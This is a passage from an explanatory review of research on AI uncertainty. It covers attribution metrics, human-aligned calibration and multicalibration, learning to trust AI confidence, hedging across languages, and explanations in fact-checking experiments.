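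| Similarity of feature rankings between runs | Higher | 0.967 | 0.005 | 0.128 |
| Uncertainty remaining as top features are replaced | Lower | 1.119 | 1.219 | 1.209 |
| Rise in rank of a feature given an extreme value | Higher | 0.719 | −0.498 | −2.012 |

SHAP did best on the first metric and almost as well as integrated gradients on the second. But its feature rankings were essentially unrelated from one run to the next. When the researchers gave a feature an extreme value, which should have made it a source of uncertainty, SHAP tended to rank it lower. A paper that reported only the first two metrics could have recommended SHAP.

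For the digit images, the rankings of pixels were almost perfectly repeatable, but patches tended to fall in the ranking when the researchers inverted them. An attribution can therefore be consistent and still miss a source of doubt that researchers added deliberately. However, the test assumes that inverting a patch makes the network less certain, which may not be true for a patch of background.

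Metrics with the same purpose can disagree. Schiller and colleagues used the extreme-value test and a comparison with a mathematical approximation to measure whether uncertainty reaches the right features, and the two sets of results were almost uncorrelated across individual examples. Scores also depended on how the network's uncertainty was estimated. On the digit images, switching off connections instead of units lowered the feature-replacement score, where lower is better, from about 0.75 to about 0.50 for every attribution technique. A better score therefore doesn't necessarily mean a better attribution technique.

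CLUE's word-insertion test likewise covers only one aspect of faithfulness. A developer training a language model to explain its doubts could also ask for an explanation several times to see whether the reasons stay the same. Another test is to add a passage that contradicts the existing evidence, confirm that the model's uncertainty rises, and check whether the explanation mentions that passage. Removing the passage should then make the doubt go away.

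## When agreement with human confidence helps the person deciding

Human expectations are a poor target for a model's confidence because they are often a poor guide to its accuracy. The best argument for using them anyway is that even perfectly calibrated confidence can be hard to combine with what a person already thinks. People usually have their own opinion when they read a confidence statement. For example, a doctor who sees "60%" beside a recommendation has usually examined the patient and already leans one way, so the decision depends on both judgments.

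In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) study yes-or-no decisions and assume that a rational person treats higher confidence as a stronger reason to act. For example, a doctor who would treat a patient when the doctor's confidence and the model's are both 70% would also do so if both were 80%. They prove that for some sets of cases, no rule of this kind leads to the best decisions, even if the model is perfectly calibrated and patients do better, on average, when the doctor is more confident.

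### A doctor and a calibrated model

In this invented example, a doctor is either sure or unsure that a treatment will help, and the model's confidence that it will help is either 40% or 60%. There are 200 patients, 50 for each combination. The table shows how many would benefit.

| | Model's confidence is 40% | Model's confidence is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor is unsure | 5 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Doctor is sure | 35 of 50 | 20 of 50 |

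The model is perfectly calibrated, since 40 of 100 patients benefit when its confidence is 40% and 60 of 100 when it is 60%. The doctor's confidence is also informative, because 55 of the 100 "sure" patients benefit, compared with 45 of the other 100. But when the doctor is sure, patients are less likely to benefit if the model's confidence is 60% than if it is 40%. This could happen if the same misleading test result raised both the doctor's confidence and the model's. When the doctor is sure and the model's confidence is low, the doctor may have noticed something in the examination that is missing from the model's data.

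| Rule for treating | Right decisions out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Treat if the doctor is sure | 110 |
| Treat if the model's confidence is 60% | 120 |
| Treat if either is true | 140 |
| Treat if exactly one is true | 150 |

The last rule is the best possible, but under it, a doctor who is sure withholds the treatment because the model's confidence is high, so a sensible doctor is unlikely to discover it. The best rule that never treats higher confidence as a reason to withhold treatment gets 140 decisions right.

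### What alignment requires

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the missing property human-alignment. Let h be the person's confidence before seeing the model's, b the model's confidence, and Y = 1 a positive outcome, such as a patient who benefits. The model is perfectly aligned if

P(Y = 1 | h, b) ≤ P(Y = 1 | h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′

In other words, if both the person and the model are at least as confident about one group of cases as about another, positive outcomes must be at least as common in the first group. The doctor's model violates this condition. When the model's confidence is 60%, 80% of patients benefit if the doctor is unsure but only 40% benefit if the doctor is sure, so the largest violation is 0.40.

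If a model's confidence is perfectly aligned with human confidence, at least one decision rule that a rational person might find is the best possible. Small violations of alignment do little harm. For example, if a right decision counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and no violation exceeds 0.02, the best rational rule makes at most five fewer right decisions per 100 than the best possible rule.

One way to achieve alignment is multicalibration, which means calibrating confidence within each of several groups and not just overall. Here the groups are the levels of the person's own confidence. A developer collects cases in which people stated their confidence before seeing the model's, and groups them by that stated confidence. The developer then sorts each group into bands by the model's confidence, and replaces the model's figure in each band with the share of positive outcomes. In the example,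 40% becomes 10% and 60% becomes 80% when the doctor is unsure, while 40% becomes 70% and 60% becomes 40% when the doctor is sure. A doctor who treats whenever the new figure is above 50% makes the best 150 decisions.

The model can be aligned without copying the doctor. After the correction, its confidence is low for half the patients the doctor is sure about and high for half of the others. If its confidence were instead 55% whenever the doctor was sure and 45% otherwise, it would still be calibrated within each group, and so technically aligned. But it would give the doctor no new information, and following it would lead to only 110 right decisions. Alignment lets a person use the information in a model's confidence, but that confidence is useful only if it separates good outcomes from bad ones among cases the person feels equally sure about.

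*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes an earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues, conducted without that extra information. People accepted an AI's recommendations more often when its confidence was high, but their decisions didn't improve, because they also struggled with the cases where the AI's confidence was low. Training a model to match human confidence would tend to produce this overlap by design.

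Multicalibration also needs outcomes in addition to a record of human confidence, so it is closer to training on correctness than to training on human uncertainty labels. The system needs the person's confidence as an input before it can produce a figure, so two doctors who differ in confidence could see different figures for the same patient. Each figure may be a better forecast for the doctor who sees it, but it no longer describes only the model's own uncertainty.

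### Evidence from four tasks and a card game

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for these effects in 15,063 predictions that 471 people made with an AI's help. The tasks were to identify a painting's period, detect sarcasm in a text, name the city in a photograph, and predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. As the theory assumes, people raised their confidence more when the AI was more confident, whatever they had first thought. The AI's help improved their predictions on all four tasks, but they did better than the AI alone only on the city task, where the AI's confidence was best aligned with theirs.

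The four tasks differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't show that alignment was the cause. Better alignment also didn't consistently bring people closer to the AI's performance. Alignment was much worse on the income task than on the paintings task (a largest violation of 0.298 compared with 0.058), yet people with help almost equaled the AI on income (an AUROC of 0.799 against 0.800) and fell well short of it on paintings (0.820 against 0.867). The researchers ask readers to treat these conclusions with caution until someone varies alignment within a single task.

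*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) varied the alignment between AI and human confidence in a card game with 703 participants. In each of 24 rounds, a participant saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. The participant then saw the AI's confidence that the card was red and could change the guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated, and the researchers varied alignment by changing which cards participants saw. In the worst-aligned group, among piles with the same AI confidence, those with more red cards tended to look less red.

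| Cards that participants saw | AI's confidence | Largest alignment violation |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Original | 0.06 |
| Skewed away from the AI's confidence | Original | 0.10 |
| Skewed towards the AI's confidence | Original | 0.20 |
| Skewed towards the AI's confidence | Multicalibrated | 0.12 |

Participants whose first guess was wrong were at least 15 percentage points more likely to switch to the better color in the two better-aligned groups than in the worst-aligned group. In the better-aligned groups, the AI's guess also differed from the participant's first guess in more kinds of game, which gave the AI more chances to correct a mistake.

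But those groups also saw different cards, so they may have made different kinds of mistakes to begin with. The last two rows of the table make a better comparison because only the AI's confidence differed between them. Multicalibration raised the share of best guesses by an estimated 2 points, whether the first guess was right or wrong. The evidence was strong when the first guess was right but weak when it was wrong, which is when help matters most. Correcting the AI's confidence to suit its users therefore helped in this game, but only a little. The correction left a violation of 0.12, so a more thorough correction might help more.

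### Learning when to trust a model

People who use a model repeatedly may learn how its confidence relates to their own. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, studied how much alignment could speed up this learning. Suppose a person has four levels of confidence and an AI has ten. Without alignment, the person may have to learn separately what to do in each of the 40 combinations, but with perfect alignment they need only four thresholds, one for each of their own confidence levels, such as "when I'm unsure, act if the AI's confidence is above 60%."

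The measure is regret, the total value a learner loses over T decisions compared with always following the best rule. If |H| and |B| are the numbers of human and AI confidence levels, the results are, up to constant factors:

- Without alignment, every way of learning has some situation in which its expected regret is at least √(|H| · |B| · T).
- With perfect alignment, a simple method can keep expected regret below √(|H| · T · log T).

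The second expression doesn't contain |B|, so alignment helps most when the AI can state many levels of confidence. Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested learning programs on data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. Programs that assumed alignment learned faster than one that didn't, even though alignment was never perfect. The income task was the exception, because positive outcomes there didn't consistently become more common as the AI's confidence rose.

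These were programs, not people, and they received the outcome after every decision. A doctor who withholds a treatment may never find out whether it would have worked.

In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 participants briefly saw moving colored dots, then an AI's judgment of which color had more dots and its confidence in that judgment. They said whether the AI was right, then immediately learned the answer. The colors actually had equal numbers of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning what the AI's confidence meant. The AI was right half the time in all four conditions.

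| AI's confidence | Accuracy in the first 10 trials | Accuracy in the last 10 of 50 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Most people learned to correct for overconfidence and underconfidence. Li and Steyvers described the process with a formula in which c is the AI's stated confidence and v is the chance of being right that a participant infers from it:

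log(v / (1 − v)) = k + w · log(c / (1 − c))

Here k is general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly the participant responds to its confidence. After each trial, the participant adjusts both according to how surprising the result was. When c is 50%, the last term is zero and only k matters. By this estimate, participants with the overconfident AI initially took "50%" to mean about 65%, but about 13% by the end. Those with the underconfident AI took it to mean about 92% by the end.

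Participants had much more trouble with reversed confidence. In that condition, 44% were still at most 60% accurate over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each other condition. These participants had stopped treating high confidence as a good sign but hadn't learned to treat it as a bad one. The doctor in the earlier example has an even harder problem, because the model's confidence is reversed only for patients the doctor is sure about. Overconfidence that still ranks answers correctly may therefore do less lasting harm than misalignment, at least where people get feedback.

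The experiment probably overstates how well people would do with a real model. Before rounding, the AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, with a calculated AUROC above 0.99. Language models' confidence is usually far less accurate than that on factual questions. Users of real models also often get feedback late or never. And because participants couldn't usefully judge the dots themselves, the experiment doesn't show whether people can learn to combine an AI's judgment with their own.

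### Hedges in the right and wrong places

In the study in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, 210 participants read recorded conversations in which a person told GPT-4.1 which puzzle piece to place. Participants couldn't see the pieces, and unless the researchers showed them the board, they had only the model's message to judge by. They rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was that the model had chosen the intended piece, and said whether they would accept the move. The rating gap in the table is the average rating for correct moves minus the average for wrong ones. The study is easy to misread as evidence that hedges designed for people help them more than a model's own uncertainty does.

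| What participants saw | How confident the model sounded | Rating gap | Correct moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 85.5 | −0.1 | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 85.7 | 16.8 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description, with hedges placed using the answers | 58.5 | 27.7 | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's uncertainty | 56.6 | 8.8 | 60.1% | 50.2% |
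| Original message and the board | 83.3 | 26.6 | 64.8% | 30.1% |

For the 27.7 figure, the researchers added the hedges themselves, knowing which moves were wrong. They hedged about half of the wrong moves and none of the correct ones. For the 8.8 figure, they asked the model in a separate request how likely each of the 24 pieces was to be the intended one, and added the same wording whenever its answer was spread widely enough over the pieces. Of these hedges, 29 were on wrong moves and 13 on correct ones.

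That means 69% of the model-based hedges were on wrong moves, only slightly more than the roughly 64% of all moves in the study that were wrong. On these moves, the model's confidence in its chosen piece had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. The two sets of hedges made the model sound about equally unsure, so the difference in rating gap came from where the hedges were. That difference shows how much a model's knowledge of its own errors matters, and 27.7 is what a model might achieve with far better knowledge than GPT-4.1 had here. Training methods such as LACIE try to improve where a model expresses doubt, which changing the wording alone can't do.

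Badly placed hedges can also lead people to reject correct moves. Among correct moves that the model's uncertainty flagged, participants accepted 87% without a hedge and 49% with one. That comparison covers few moves, and the researchers didn't test it for significance. Model-based hedges also didn't significantly narrow the rating gap compared with the description alone.

The description accounts for much of the improvement. It let participants compare the piece described with the one the person had asked for, which raised the rating gap from about zero to 16.8 points without making the model sound any less sure. Adding the researchers' hedges raised the gap by another 11 points, but that increase wasn't statistically significant.

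### The same hedge in different languages

Even a well-placed hedge works only if readers take it as a sign of doubt, which can depend on the language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested this with bilingual people who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese, with 45 people for each language pair. Participants saw a difficult geography question and only the opening of a model's answer, such as "I think it's...", then chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up.

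The researchers also measured how often models' strongly worded answers were wrong, using exam questions translated into each language. They multiplied the two rates to estimate how often a person would rely on a strongly worded answer that is wrong. The table gives their results for GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly worded answers that people relied on | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
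| Strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Estimated reliance on wrong answers | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese, as Japanese speakers do, and 59% of its expressions of confidence in that language were weak. But the same bilingual participants were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, presumably because a hedge that is normal politeness gives little evidence of doubt. A model that copies how often people hedge in each language can therefore sound natural while its hedges stop being useful as warnings.

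The estimates in the last row are rough because they combine reliance measured on geography questions with errors measured on exam questions. The difference in how people read hedges doesn't depend on those estimates, and it suggests that a table for converting confidence into phrases, like the one in Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, needs to be tested separately in each language.

### Explanations and the evidence behind them

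If people benefit from having something to check, an explanation of why a model is unsure might help more than a hedge. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Show me the evidence*, a fact-checking experiment that also forms a chapter of Sun's thesis. Each of 208 participants judged eight claims, and for each claim they saw an AI's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two documents they could open. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, which the researchers produced with CLUE and lightly edited. Instead of an explanation, a control group saw the verdict and certainty restated in words. Participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

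Warren and colleagues expected the uncertainty explanations to be more useful than the verdict explanations and to make people less likely to accept wrong verdicts. Their main findings include neither advantage. Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful information, regardless of whether the AI was right, how certain it was, or whether they had seen an explanation. The slight preference for CLUE's explanations in the earlier study by Sun and colleagues doesn't show that those explanations improve decisions.

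In a pilot study, people concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers added a time limit and changed the question to draw attention to the AI's output. Participants still valued the documents most, which makes their preference more convincing. But the documents were one click away on the same screen, which makes it less convincing. In an earlier experiment that Warren and colleagues cite, people could reach outside sources only by following links, and they did so only 22% to 28% of the time.

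Participants found explanations most helpful when the AI was right or highly certain, which is when they needed help least. Those who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to use the documents. Participants consulted the documents less when they had an explanation, but returned to them when it seemed insufficient or flawed. This is a reasonable way to save time if readers can recognize bad explanations, but a convincing explanation of a wrong verdict gives them no reason to check the documents.
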